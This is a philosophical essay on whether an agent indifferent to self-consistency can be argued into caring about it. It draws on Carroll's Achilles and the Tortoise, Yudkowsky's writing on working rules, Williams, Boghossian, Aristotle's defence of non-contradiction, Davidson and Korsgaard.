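# Can an agent that does not care about self-consistency be rationally persuaded to care about it?

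## What the question asks

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. People often argue by pointing out that someone's opinions conflict and expecting that person to give one up. This relies on the person wanting to be consistent. Holbo (2016), in *Philosophical consistency about politics*, calls consistency "the most common currency of political debate". But this kind of argument does not move a person who admits the conflict and does not mind it. Philosophers disagree about whether any argument could rationally persuade such a person to care, and their disagreement soon becomes one about what reasoning requires and what a reason is.

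In 2009, a commenter on Less Wrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, wrote that for anyone who does not care about consistency "there's really no way to be argued into caring about it", whether rationally or by "unconscious logic". The comment appeared under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009). It said that only "pushing a motivational button" could work, and that someone else could do this only by "flailing about at random" unless they had a very detailed model of the person's mind. The reason given in the same exchange is that self-consistency is "the most basic aspect of effective thought".

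There are three claims here, and they can come apart:

- No rational route leads from not caring about consistency to caring about it.
- Only a motivational push can bring the change about.
- Without a detailed model of the target's mind, an outsider's push is guesswork.

Someone could grant that arguments fail and still think that crude pushes, such as praise or ridicule, work fairly often on people nobody has modelled in detail. Someone else could hold that a good argument reaches a few of these people and a well-aimed push reaches many more. The claim about argument is largely philosophical, since it depends on what must be true of a hearer for an argument to persuade them, while experiments can test the claim about guesswork. The commenter applies the claim about guesswork to "someone else", which leaves open that people might work out which pushes would change them.

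Yudkowsky's essay shows why this mattered to the forum. He asks what a teacher could teach, without mentioning religion, that would cause students to lose their religion, and he imagines surveying them five years later and comparing them with a control group. His candidates include the rules of evidence and Occam's razor. The plan works only if students learn a general rule, see that one of their own beliefs breaks it, and feel that they must do something about it. A student who saw the conflict but didn't care would pass the course and keep the belief. The commenter's remark comes just after an exchange over whether a rationalist may endorse "spirituality" where doing so has good effects. The discussion that follows is mostly about whether inconsistent people are easy to manipulate.

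### Consistency and coherence

Strictly speaking, only things that can be true or false can be consistent. Preferences and intentions are neither true nor false, but they can still conflict. Philosophers use "coherence" for the wider notion of beliefs, degrees of belief, preferences and intentions fitting together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example of inconsistent beliefs. A person believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. The entry also gives an example involving intentions, in which someone intends to buy groceries today, believes she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike.

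Degrees of belief, or credences, are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident a person is. The probability of a claim and the probability of its denial must add up to 1, so a person who is 0.61 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 confident that it will not has credences that add up to 0.01 too much. Each number may be reasonable on its own. The evidence might permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in rain, and correspondingly either 0.4 or 0.39 in no rain, in which case the person's only mistake is combining 0.61 with 0.4.

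Preferences clash when they run in a circle. In *What is (in)coherence?*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip imagines an academic planning his Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because he can do it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to re-watching a television series, because choosing television over the homeless seems callous. If he also prefers watching television to working on the article, then whichever plan he picks, he prefers another.

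Consistency in attitudes over time is harder to judge. Suppose someone resolves on Sunday to go running on Thursday, then stays in on Thursday without having learned anything new or reconsidered. That looks inconsistent. If a doctor had advised rest on Wednesday, staying in would be sensible. The blog post *In Praise of Consistency* distinguishes holding two positions at once from keeping one position over time, and interprets Emerson's attack on "foolish consistency" as aimed at people who never change their minds, even after a new insight. Philosophers still dispute whether the requirements of rationality apply across time or only at each moment.

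A person can judge that attitudes clash without having a view about which of them is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks he should drop the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist thinks he should drop the second, and someone with no political views has no opinion, but all of them can agree that the combination is irrational. Philosophers call having attitudes that fit together structural rationality. Substantive rationality, by contrast, is responding to normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of a belief or act whether or not they move anyone. A believer in astrology may have entirely coherent beliefs and still ignore the evidence.

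Charges of inconsistency are so common in debate partly because the accuser needs no expertise in the subject. But Ravi learns from such a charge that he has to give up at least one of his views, but not which one. Asking him to care about consistency means asking him to care about how his attitudes fit together, in addition to whatever he cares about on taxes.

Philosophers have mostly listed examples of incoherence without saying what makes them incoherent. Worsnip offers a definition that bears on whether an agent untroubled by incoherence is possible. On his account, a set of attitudes is jointly incoherent if and only if it is partly constitutive of those attitudes that any agent who holds them is disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. Full transparency requires that the agent knows and consciously believes that she has all the attitudes, with no self-deception and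 no part of her mind isolated from the rest, but it does not require her to think that they break any rule.

Worsnip's main example is a woman who intends to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating, and who believes that the only way to do so is to phone today. She might, as people often do, never form the intention to call, because the call would be awkward and she avoids thinking about her plan to tell her friend and the need to call together. But if she announced, with all this clearly in mind, that she absolutely intends to tell her friend, that calling today is the only way, and that she has no intention of calling, Worsnip thinks we would take it for a joke. If she meant it, he thinks, she would not really count as intending to tell her friend, though she might wish to or think it would be good.

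If that is right, an agent who sees all her attitudes clearly and feels no pull to revise them is either very unusual or wrongly described, in that what looked like a conflicting belief or intention was something weaker. Worsnip hedges this by saying that human agents are "at least normally" unable to sustain such combinations, or find it difficult. He also acknowledges the worry that there is no combination *every* agent would be disposed to drop, and that his approach is armchair psychology. An agent who sustained an obvious conflict without difficulty would be the counterexample these critics need, if they could show that she really held the attitudes.

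### Being consistent and caring about it

Caring about consistency means being disposed to treat a conflict one notices among one's own attitudes as something to repair. A person with four opinions on unrelated subjects may be consistent by luck, without caring about consistency. Caring about consistency doesn't guarantee it either. Holbo doubts that anyone apart from "obvious monomaniacs" is highly consistent about politics at every level, from high principle down to partisan practice, and he thinks every attractive view has major tensions.

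*You're allowed to be inconsistent*, an essay of practical advice, advises readers to treat their inconsistencies as bugs but allows them to leave some unfixed for now, because resolving them all at once tends to suppress objections that a person feels but can't yet put into words. Someone who follows this advice cares about consistency but is deliberately inconsistent for the time being, so leaving a conflict unresolved doesn't show that she is indifferent to consistency.

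The word "noticed" in the definition also matters. Stafford, in *Barnacle Geese, Bright Lines and The Regulation of Beliefs*, points out that one can reconcile any apparently inconsistent set of facts by inventing a further principle or circumstance. A person caught taking more than a fair share of the fruit can declare that apples are worth ten times as much as pears. The argument is then about whether this excuse is consistent with other judgements. People who do this can be maddening to argue with, but they are not indifferent to the conflict, because someone who was would not need an excuse.

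A person can care about consistency for its own sake or as a means to something else. A shopkeeper may want her accounts to agree only because the tax office checks them, while her bookkeeper is bothered by a discrepancy that nobody will ever see. The shopkeeper has an instrumental reason, one that depends on an end she already has. If her kind of caring counts, the commenter's claim about argument looks much less secure, since it seems easy enough to tell people how their inconsistencies get in the way of what they want. But a person who wants an end, believes that consistency is necessary for it, and still does not set about becoming consistent is incoherent in the same way as the shopper who will not get on her bike. If she is indifferent to that conflict too, the instrumental argument will not persuade her.

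### Four agents

"Does not care about consistency" could describe at least four different agents.

The most extreme agent has no working rule of inference. She believes that the match is off if it rains and that it is raining, but she does not conclude that the match is off. She may accept a sentence that describes the missing step, but that only gives her another belief, whereas a working rule is one that the mind carries out. Following any argument requires making some inference, so no argument can persuade her. The remark about "the most basic aspect of effective thought" fits this agent best.

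The *indifferent agent* does follow arguments to their conclusions, but he doesn't care whether those conclusions conflict. One chain of reasoning leads him to conclude that his landlord is honest, and another that his landlord cheated him over the deposit. When asked, he agrees that both cannot be true, but he leaves the conflict unresolved. A good enough argument might convince him that he ought to resolve it, but he might still not intend to. Believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it is itself a form of incoherence, and he may not care about that either. The question is really about this agent, and he is the hardest to classify.

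Some people care about self-consistency but still hold conflicting beliefs, because they have not compared the two, are tired, or find the subject painful. Such a person can look exactly like the indifferent agent until somebody points out the conflict and she starts to repair it. Rational persuasion of this sort happens every day, but it is not evidence for or against the commenter's claim, because the person already cared about consistency.

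Finally, some people accept certain contradictions on principle, as a few logicians do with paradoxes. They have arguments for their position that others can dispute with them, and they may tolerate no other inconsistency.

So the answer may well be "no" for the agent who cannot infer and "yes" for the one who has a principle, and neither answer would help much with the man with the landlord. One person can also be a different kind of agent on different subjects. Yudkowsky's examples are Nobel laureates with religious beliefs, whose professional standards of evidence nobody doubts. He thinks they lack an explicit understanding of why those standards work and apply everywhere. A commenter replied that such people have the tools but lack the incentive to use them on religion. Another thought incentives were beside the point, because people do not notice their own beliefs *as* beliefs and so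 never think of testing them. Only the explanation about incentives describes something close to indifference. If Yudkowsky is right, these people need teaching, and if the second commenter is right, they care about consistency but fail to achieve it.

### Persuasion and other influence

Rational persuasion changes an agent's mind by offering considerations that the agent weighs and accepts as reasons. Motivational influence works on desires, emotions or habits, whether or not it also supplies a reason. An example from the philosopher John Broome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells for another purpose, shows the difference. Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she doesn't know about it, so eating the fish would not be irrational. Telling her about it would be a simple case of rational persuasion.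 Making the fish smell revolting would also stop her, but that would be motivational influence. An agent that does not care about self-consistency resembles a Lois who is told about the salmonella, agrees that it is there, and eats the fish anyway.

Her case also separates the question of whether there is a reason to be consistent from the question of whether that reason could move someone who does not already care about consistency. A philosopher might answer yes to the first and no to the second.

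Some influence is hard to classify. Suppose a manager lectures her staff about punctuality but is always late herself. A colleague points this out in front of everyone, and from then on she arrives on time. The charge was true and identified a real conflict between her words and her conduct, so she could have weighed it as a reason, but it was also humiliating. Classifying the case requires knowing what she would have done in other circumstances. If the same words in private would have changed her just as much, she was moved by the reason. If an equally humiliating but false charge would also have changed her, she was moved by shame. Quite possibly neither would have been enough, and she needed the shame to make her attend to the reason. The commenter's division between arguing and pushing buttons has no obvious place for that outcome, and an experimenter who saw only that she had become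 punctual could not distinguish it from the other two.

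## The case that no argument can reach such an agent

The 2009 commenter gave one short reason for thinking that nobody can argue an agent into caring about consistency. A better case starts from Lewis Carroll's humorous dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. The dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

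### The Tortoise's list

The Tortoise takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid and has Achilles write it in a notebook. In slightly modernised wording, it runs:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

A reader might grant that conclusion Z follows from premises A and B but doubt A or B. Another might accept A and B but not accept that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

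Achilles asks him to accept the link:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it down. Achilles says that he must now accept Z, because it follows from A, B and C. But that is another "if" statement, the Tortoise points out, and someone might fail to see that it is true. So Achilles writes it down as well:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

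The Tortoise accepts D and asks what would happen if he still refused Z. Achilles says that Logic would take him "by the throat" and force him. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles writes E in the notebook. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

The list never yields Z because Achilles treats the step from the premises to Z as a missing premise. Each time he writes the step down, the Tortoise accepts it as another premise but still has to infer Z from the list. The additions don't give Z any more support, either. A and B guarantee Z on their own, and C only states that they do. D has the form "if A, and B, and (if A and B then Z), then Z", which is true whatever A, B and Z are about. The same goes for E and every premise after it.

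Carroll explained to the editor of *Mind* that the puzzle depends on distinguishing the truth of the "if" part, the truth of the "then" part, and the validity of the step between them. The usual moral is that a rule of inference is not a premise. In *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, Engel (2005) thinks this leaves a puzzle unsolved, since the Tortoise never disputes that the conclusion Z follows from the premises A and B. Engel asks whether A and B imply Z, whether someone with good reason to believe A and B can reasonably believe Z, and what moves her mind to believe it. Answering yes to the first two questions can leave the third open. Engel tries giving the Tortoise stronger statements, such as that correct reasoning requires accepting Z and that this requirement has an absolute rational justification. The Tortoise can agree to both and still not accept Z.

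The indifferent agent who agrees that he ought to resolve a conflict, and leaves it alone, is in a similar position.

### A belief pool with and without a rule

Yudkowsky, whose essay prompted the 2009 comment, had already written about Carroll's dialogue in *Created Already in Motion* (2008). He pictures a mind as a pool of beliefs plus processes that act on the pool. He calls these processes "dynamics", which means the same as "working rules". The Tortoise lacks *modus ponens*, the working rule that takes a mind from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y".

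Suppose a pool contains two beliefs, "it is raining" (R) and "if it is raining, the match is off" (R → O). The table shows what happens to this pool with and without the rule.

| Stage | No rule running | Modus ponens running |
|---|---|---|
| Start | R; R → O | R; R → O |
| After a moment's thought | R; R → O | R; R → O; **O** |
| After a helpful friend adds "if R and R → O, then O" | R; R → O; the friend's sentence | R; R → O; O; the friend's sentence |

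The friend can keep adding sentences to the pool with no rule, but "the match is off" will never appear in it. It appears immediately in the pool with the rule, even though no sentence there mentions modus ponens. Yudkowsky compares the friend's efforts with the first pool to trying to find a computer program so persuasive that it will run on a rock.

A working rule is a description of how the mind behaves, so it does not need a second rule that tells the mind to apply it. In the same way, a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils does not need another device to make it do so. The Tortoise might object that the rule does need a second rule, and then a third, but that would be right only if the rule were an instruction that the mind had to read and obey.

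Yudkowsky makes the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle". A mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and that a toddler is on the tracks. It concludes by modus ponens that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. But it will do nothing unless it has a working rule that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the part that controls its movements. Telling it that doing fuzzle things is itself fuzzle just adds another label. Even a proof that minds which act on the label are more fuzzle than minds which don't would help only if the mind already had a rule for replacing its own program with one it believed to be more fuzzle.

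The same holds for repairing conflicts as for rescuing toddlers. Suppose the man with conflicting beliefs about his landlord also believes that an honest landlord would not have cheated him. He will soon infer by modus ponens that the landlord did not cheat him, while still believing that the landlord did. He will keep both beliefs unless he has a further rule for dealing with such pairs. If we tell him that contradictory beliefs need repair, he will correctly conclude that these two need repair, but he may still leave them alone.

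Yudkowsky's last case does allow for persuasion, however. If a mind changes its working rules when it becomes convinced that others would be better, an argument can lead it to adopt a new one. People can do something like this, though slowly. A driver who accepts that she should check her mirrors more often can practise until she does it without thinking.

### The pessimist's argument

Someone who agrees with the 2009 commenter could argue like this:

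1. An argument moves a hearer only by showing that refusing its conclusion conflicts with something the hearer accepts.
2. Conflicts among its own attitudes do not move the indifferent agent.
3. So no argument moves the indifferent agent.
4. So no argument moves it to care about consistency.

The reasoning is valid, and premise 2 is little more than the definition of an indifferent agent, so any weakness is in premise 1. That premise does fit much ordinary argument. When somebody grants your premises but not your conclusion, your last resort is usually to point out that she is contradicting herself. Achilles' threat about the throat is of this kind, and it has no force if the hearer does not mind contradicting herself.

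Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, the predecessor to *Created Already in Motion*, claims that for every argument, however convincing we find it, there is a possible mind that rejects it. This may seem to support the pessimist. One of his reasons is that, even if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This reason is weak by itself, because the number of chances is irrelevant if the claim follows from what it is to be a mind. Some philosophers think that anything that counts as a mind must draw at least some inferences.

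His other argument is better. Suppose that when a mind accepts an argument, one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. Physics allows an engineer to build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, and a little grey man who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. So whether an argument compels assent depends on the mind that processes it. Minds can also disagree without either using bad logic. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two minds see four red balls and one white one drawn from a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, and the other gives 2/7. They use the same rule for learning from evidence but started with different assumptions about the barrel.

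But the pessimist needs a stronger claim, that every argument fails with every indifferent agent. Even if for every argument there is a mind that rejects it, it does not follow that any one mind rejects them all. The little grey man blocks one argument on one occasion, and a different argument might succeed later. Yudkowsky also allows that some arguments might move any neurologically intact human being, and the forum was discussing human beings.

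A claim isn't arbitrary just because some possible mind would reject it. In 2013 another contributor to the forum made this point by extending Yudkowsky's claim to mathematics and science. Some possible minds do not follow modus ponens. Others believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, and when they hear that this way of predicting has always failed, they take that as a reason to expect it to work next time. There could also be a young-earth creationist whom no evidence would persuade, but we don't conclude that the age of the earth is a matter of taste. Likewise, if an argument for consistency fails to move some agent, that doesn't make consistency a matter of taste.

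One could reply that we care only about arguments that would persuade any sufficiently sane mind. That is reasonable, but we would need a test of sanity that is independent of the argument. If we call the man with the landlord insane because he does not mind contradicting himself, then "every sane mind cares about consistency" is true only because of how we have defined "sane".

### Reasons and present motives

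The philosopher Bernard Williams's 1979 account of reasons supports the pessimist in a different way. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she has now. These motives include desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Deliberation can correct false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and has mistaken petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams also let deliberation include imagination, which can lead a person to want something new.

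Suppose that no such route leads from the indifferent agent's motives to caring about conflicts. On Williams's view, the agent then has no reason to care about them, and anyone who tells it otherwise is saying something false. This is a stronger conclusion than the regress supports, because the regress leaves open that the agent has a good reason and ignores it.

I doubt that believers can have only internal reasons of Williams's kind. His claim was about reasons for action, and the pessimist needs a further argument to apply it to beliefs. A bank statement showing that the landlord kept the deposit seems to be a reason to believe that he kept it, whatever the tenant wants. It is also unclear whether sound deliberation includes resolving conflicts among one's attitudes, and this is most of what the two sides disagree about. If it does, it would lead the indifferent agent to resolve his own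 conflicts, and Williams's condition would not prevent him from having a reason to do so. If it doesn't, he may have no reason at all.

Externalists reject Williams's condition and hold that a person can have a reason that connects with none of her motives. An externalist can be right that the indifferent agent has a reason to be consistent and still have no way to persuade him. But Williams's view doesn't help the pessimist if the agent wants something that his inconsistency prevents him from getting, because he then has a motive from which deliberation can start.

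### Which agents the argument covers

The pessimist is right that no argument can reach an agent with no working rules, but it is doubtful that such an agent has the beliefs we attributed to her. Engel cites Max Black's view that to describe someone as understanding and accepting "P" and "if P then Q", but not accepting "Q", is to describe nothing at all. Paul Boghossian, who wrote the first half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, finds a similar idea compelling. He suggests that we grasp the concept "if" if and only if we are disposed to reason by modus ponens. If so, an agent with no working rules stores sentences but has no beliefs, which is why no argument can persuade her.

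For agents who do draw inferences, Carroll's regress gives us grounds to reject premise 1. Suppose that a hearer could accept Z only after noticing that refusing it would conflict with A and B. That is a further judgement, and to get from it to accepting Z she would need to notice another conflict, and so on without end, just as Achilles has to keep adding premises to his notebook. At some point an agent has to go from premises to a conclusion without first relying on a judgement about how they are connected, including the judgement that refusing the conclusion would conflict with the premises.

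Boghossian reaches a similar result about justification. In his example, he learns from a schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. The calendar tells him that it is the 20th, so he concludes by modus ponens that she is playing today. Suppose that this conclusion is justified only if he can know that the inference is valid. He might know that every inference of that form is valid, but to apply this knowledge he would have to reason that this inference has that form and is therefore valid. That reasoning also uses modus ponens, so he would have to be entitled to use the rule before he could become entitled to use it. Boghossian concludes that some inferences must justify their conclusions even though they are "blind", meaning that the thinker relies on no knowledge about the rule.

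He also objects to theories on which we are justified in keeping our beliefs and methods until some incoherence turns up. He says we can't tell what coheres with what without some prior conception of what follows from what. This counts against the commenter's remark that self-consistency is "the most basic aspect of effective thought". To see that "he is honest" conflicts with "he cheated me", the tenant has to infer from one that the other is false. So an agent must be able to make inferences before it can detect a conflict, let alone be bothered by one.

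Barry Stroud, whom Engel quotes, held that whenever a person bases one belief on others, there must be some "non propositional" factor in addition to everything she believes. Simon Blackburn made the corresponding claim about decisions in an essay for the dialogue's centenary. In his example, a diner who prefers lettuce to souvlaki must now choose. However many premises we add about how right or rational it is to prefer lettuce, a Tortoise at the table will agree with them all and still not order. Blackburn concludes that deliberation ends in a decision only with a "brute extra" that facts and reason do not control.

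If persuasion always depends on something in the hearer that no argument supplied, that dependence can't be what makes arguments fail with the indifferent agent. Someone who reads a train timetable and leaves for the station also needed something no argument supplied, and she was still persuaded. The pessimist has to show that the indifferent agent lacks the particular thing an argument for consistency would need.

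If people draw conclusions because of a blind disposition, arguing with them might seem only to trigger that disposition, not to persuade them rationally. Engel raises a version of this worry against the idea that the extra factor is habit. Habit would explain why people infer as they do, but not why their reasons are good. He thinks that inferring needs no belief about rules but must still be the exercise of a rational capacity, although he admits that the usual accounts of that capacity are unsatisfactory. Boghossian suggests that a person is blameless in following a rule if she could not have the relevant concept without following it. He recognises that this can't be right for every concept. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with rules that let anyone infer "A tonk B" from "A", and then "B" from "A tonk B", so that any claim would follow from any other. A rule may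 therefore be part of what defines a word and still be a bad rule, so Boghossian has to restrict his suggestion to concepts that are not defective in ways like this.

With premise 1 gone, the tenant is no longer out of reach. Suppose that he reasons by modus ponens and usually acts on his conclusions about how to get what he wants. He is about to rent another flat from the same landlord, and he could pay someone to record its condition before he moves in. He might reason as follows:

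- I want to get this deposit back.
- If the landlord cheats his tenants, I should pay for the record. If he is honest, I can save the money.
- I believe that he is honest and I also believe that he cheated me, so my beliefs don't tell me whether to pay.
- So I had better find out which of them is wrong.

The contradiction itself never has to trouble him. He only has to see that it makes his beliefs useless for one of his purposes, as a flat battery would make his torch useless. Arguments that inconsistent people lose money through their bets and trades are more general versions of this. He could reach the conclusion and still not act on it. But if he never acted on conclusions like this one, he would also fail to buy food after concluding that he needed some, which would be a more urgent problem than the one with his landlord.

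A man might respond to what his ends require and still be indifferent to self-consistency, though the pessimist may deny this. Finding a means to an end is different from repairing a conflict once somebody points it out. He might work out that he needs to buy milk, and buy it, but still shrug when told that two of his plans for Saturday can't both happen.

A fairer complaint is that he has decided to check only one pair of beliefs, whereas caring about consistency is a general disposition. A longer argument could persuade him to check more widely. Many of the things he wants depend on his having accurate beliefs, and he can't tell in advance which conflicts will stop him from getting what he wants, so he would do well to look into any conflict he notices. If he accepts this, he has adopted a policy, which may become a disposition with practice. He would then care about consistency as a means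 to other things, as the shopkeeper cares about her accounts.

To keep the conclusion, the pessimist has to replace both premises:

1. An argument moves a hearer only by way of working rules and motives that the hearer already has.
2. The indifferent agent has no working rules and motives that would lead it to care about consistency, whatever premises an arguer supplied.

The new premise 1 is well supported, since it is roughly what Stroud and Blackburn take from the regress. But the new premise 2 is now a claim about what a particular agent wants and how it reasons, so it is no longer true by definition. It may be true of one person and false of another who shrugs in the same way, or true of someone on one subject only. For example, an arguer has much less to appeal to with a man who holds contradictory opinions about the character of Richard III, and will never act on either, than with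 the tenant.

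## The case that anyone who thinks is already committed to consistency

The tenant with contradictory beliefs about his landlord draws inferences, makes plans and talks to people about his deposit. Some philosophers think that doing any of these things already commits him to consistency, even if he says he doesn't mind contradictions. If they are right, a persuader only has to show him a commitment he already has. The oldest argument of this kind is Aristotle's. His opponents went further than the tenant and said that contradictions could be true.

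### Aristotle's demand that the denier say something

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls the principle of non-contradiction the most certain of all principles. This is the principle that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. He says that people who demand a proof of it lack education, because a proof needs premises, and if every premise needed its own proof, the proofs would never end. He also challenges them to name a more evident principle from which it could be proved.

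Aristotle also could not refute the denier by catching him in a contradiction. Socrates refuted people by getting them to agree to things that conflicted with what they had just said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* points out that this opponent claims not to care about such conflicts. Aristotle says that people who insist on being compelled by argument want something impossible, because they ask him to show that they contradict themselves after announcing that contradictions can be true. The pessimist assumed that an argument works only by confronting hearers with a conflict they mind, but Aristotle needed one that works in some other way.

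His solution is to ask the opponent to say something that means something both to himself and to someone else. A single word will do. Aristotle does not ask for a statement that something is or is not the case, since the opponent could complain that this takes the principle for granted. Suppose that the opponent says "man", and that the word means "two-footed animal". The argument then goes roughly like this:

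1. "Man" means "two-footed animal".
2. So if it is true to call something a man, that thing must be a two-footed animal.
3. If it must be one, it is impossible for it not to be one.
4. So it cannot be true at the same time that the thing is a man and that it is not a man.

Aristotle allows the opponent to say that the word has several meanings, as long as their number is limited, because a different word could then stand for each. If the number is unlimited, the word means nothing and the opponent has not said anything. Pointing out that other people might use "not-man" for what we call "man" does not help the opponent, because the dispute is about the thing, not its name.

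The opponent can also refuse to speak. Aristotle thinks it absurd to argue with such a person, whom he calls "no better than a vegetable". The silent opponent is in much the same position as the agent with no working rules, whom no argument can persuade.

Aristotle holds his opponent responsible for the proof, since the opponent supplied the meaningful word. He says of him that "while disowning reason he listens to reason". This persuasion is unusual because it gives the opponent no new information about the world. Aristotle hopes the opponent will notice that he has ruled something out by using a word at all.

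A person's actions can show that he accepts the principle of non-contradiction, even if he says nothing. Someone who denies the principle still walks to Megara when he thinks he ought to, and he avoids a well in his path. Evidently he does not think that falling in is equally good and not good. One might answer that he only acts *as if* he had definite beliefs about wells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he must then explain how this "as-if belief" differs from belief, and that it may commit him to the principle just as firmly.

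### How much the refutation proves

Aristotle's opponent holds that anything can both have and lack any attribute. One word with a definite meaning is enough to refute this view, but not to refute someone who accepts only a few contradictions. Dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, often cite the sentence "I am lying", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. A dialetheist can mean "two-footed animal" by "man", avoid walking into wells, and still think that the sentence is both true and false. The refutation therefore falls well short of showing that no contradiction is true.

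Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle meant to show that the principle is true or only that nobody can disbelieve it. He argues from what speakers must do to mean anything. In 1968 Barry Stroud objected that arguments of this kind show how we have to think, not how the world is. That objection matters less here, because a conclusion about how the tenant has to think could be enough for someone trying to persuade him to care about consistency.

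Aristotle claims that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be, and that people who say they do are not reporting what they believe. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz examined Aristotle's proof in 1910, and Epoché Magazine (2024) quotes the reconstruction. According to the reconstruction, a mind that held two contradictory beliefs would have opposed characteristics at the same time. Nothing can have these, so no mind can hold both beliefs.

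This is a bad argument, because believing that something is false is different from not believing that it is true, and a person can believe both that it is true and that it is false. We said that the tenant believes his landlord is honest and also believes that he is not. It would be contradictory to say that the tenant believes his landlord is honest and also does not believe it, but we didn't say that. Łukasiewicz concluded that the claim about belief is at most an empirical law, which would make it a matter for psychologists.

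The tenant agrees that his two beliefs cannot both be true, so he already accepts the principle Aristotle is defending and is not really his opponent. Aristotle comes closer to addressing him when he writes that people who have opinions rather than knowledge should be all the more anxious about the truth, just as a sick man should be more anxious about his health than a healthy man. That is good advice for someone who wants to get better, but the tenant may not think anything is wrong with him.

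### Davidson on having beliefs at all

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar argument about beliefs in essays from the 1980s, including "Paradoxes of Irrationality" and "Incoherence and Irrationality". He asks how one person could find out what another believes. If a woman says it is raining, we can credit her with that belief only by assuming that she has many other beliefs about rain, such as that it is water and that it falls from the sky. If she also tells us that rain is dry, that it has never fallen anywhere and that she is standing in it now, we begin to doubt that she is talking about rain. An interpreter who found contradictions everywhere would have more reason to suspect his own translation than to conclude that the speaker was very inconsistent.

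Davidson thinks this is a fact about belief, and not just about interpreters. A belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. If too many of a person's beliefs conflict, there is no longer anything in particular that the person believes. So an agent can have inconsistent beliefs only if its beliefs are largely consistent, and an agent that cared so little about consistency that it let conflicts multiply without limit would end up with no beliefs. On this view, nobody needs an argument for adopting the basic standards of rationality, because anyone able to decide whether to adopt them already has them.

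He did not deny that people are irrational. One of his examples, taken from Freud, is a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that it won't hurt anyone. On the way home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back to the park and puts the branch where he found it. The man has a reason for each step. Going back is irrational, if it is irrational at all, because he had judged that, all things considered, it wasn't worth the trouble, and he went anyway. His wish to move the branch was a reason for going back. It also caused him to ignore his own principle of acting on his overall judgement, but it was not a reason to ignore that principle.

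To explain how this can happen, Davidson supposes that the mind has parts. Each part is fairly consistent internally, and one can affect another without giving it a reason. He thinks something similar happens when people reform themselves. A woman who sets out to change a desire she disapproves of has a reason for doing so, but the reason does not come from that desire. Coming to care about consistency could be a change of this sort, in which case the 2009 commenter's choice between arguing and pushing buttons would not describe it very well.

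One objection to Davidson's argument is that a mind too muddled for anyone to interpret might still have beliefs. He would reply that a fully informed interpreter could discover every fact about what people believe. That theory of the mind is contested, so a persuader would do better not to depend on it.

Even if Davidson is right that an agent's beliefs must be largely consistent, his argument doesn't explain how the agent keeps them so. When a woman looks out of the window and sees that the rain has stopped, she no longer believes that it is raining. She never held both beliefs, so she had no conflict to notice or repair. A mind could keep most of its beliefs consistent in this way and be indifferent to the few conflicts that remained. A follower of Davidson can fairly say that every mind needs some process that removes old beliefs when new ones contradict them, since conflicts would otherwise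 pile up. But that process might be as automatic as the narrowing of a pupil in bright light, and involve no concern for consistency.

Worsnip's account of incoherence, unlike Davidson's claim about the overall pattern, concerns each conflict that a person sees clearly. If Worsnip is right, the tenant either feels some pull to give up one of his two conflicting beliefs or never really held both. But Worsnip's claim does not follow from Davidson's, and how much conflict the overall pattern can contain is a separate question.

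### Korsgaard on acting as one agent

Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), argues from action instead of belief. Suppose a woman wants to stay in bed and also wants to catch an early train. If the stronger desire simply moves her body, then on Korsgaard's view something inside her has produced a movement, but she has not acted. For the movement to be hers, she has to choose between her desires on a principle she regards as her own. The principle also has to apply beyond this one morning, because if she is ready to drop it whenever a desire pulls the other way, following it is no different from being moved by one desire after another. So to act at all, she has to make herself into a single agent by holding to principles.

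Korsgaard finds two such principles in Kant. His hypothetical imperative requires people to take the means to their ends, and his categorical imperative requires them to act only on principles that could be universal laws. The shopper who will not get on her bike breaks the hypothetical imperative, which is the requirement of coherence. Korsgaard also thinks nobody can avoid these requirements by declining to act. She calls acting "our plight", because in any situation doing nothing is also something we do.

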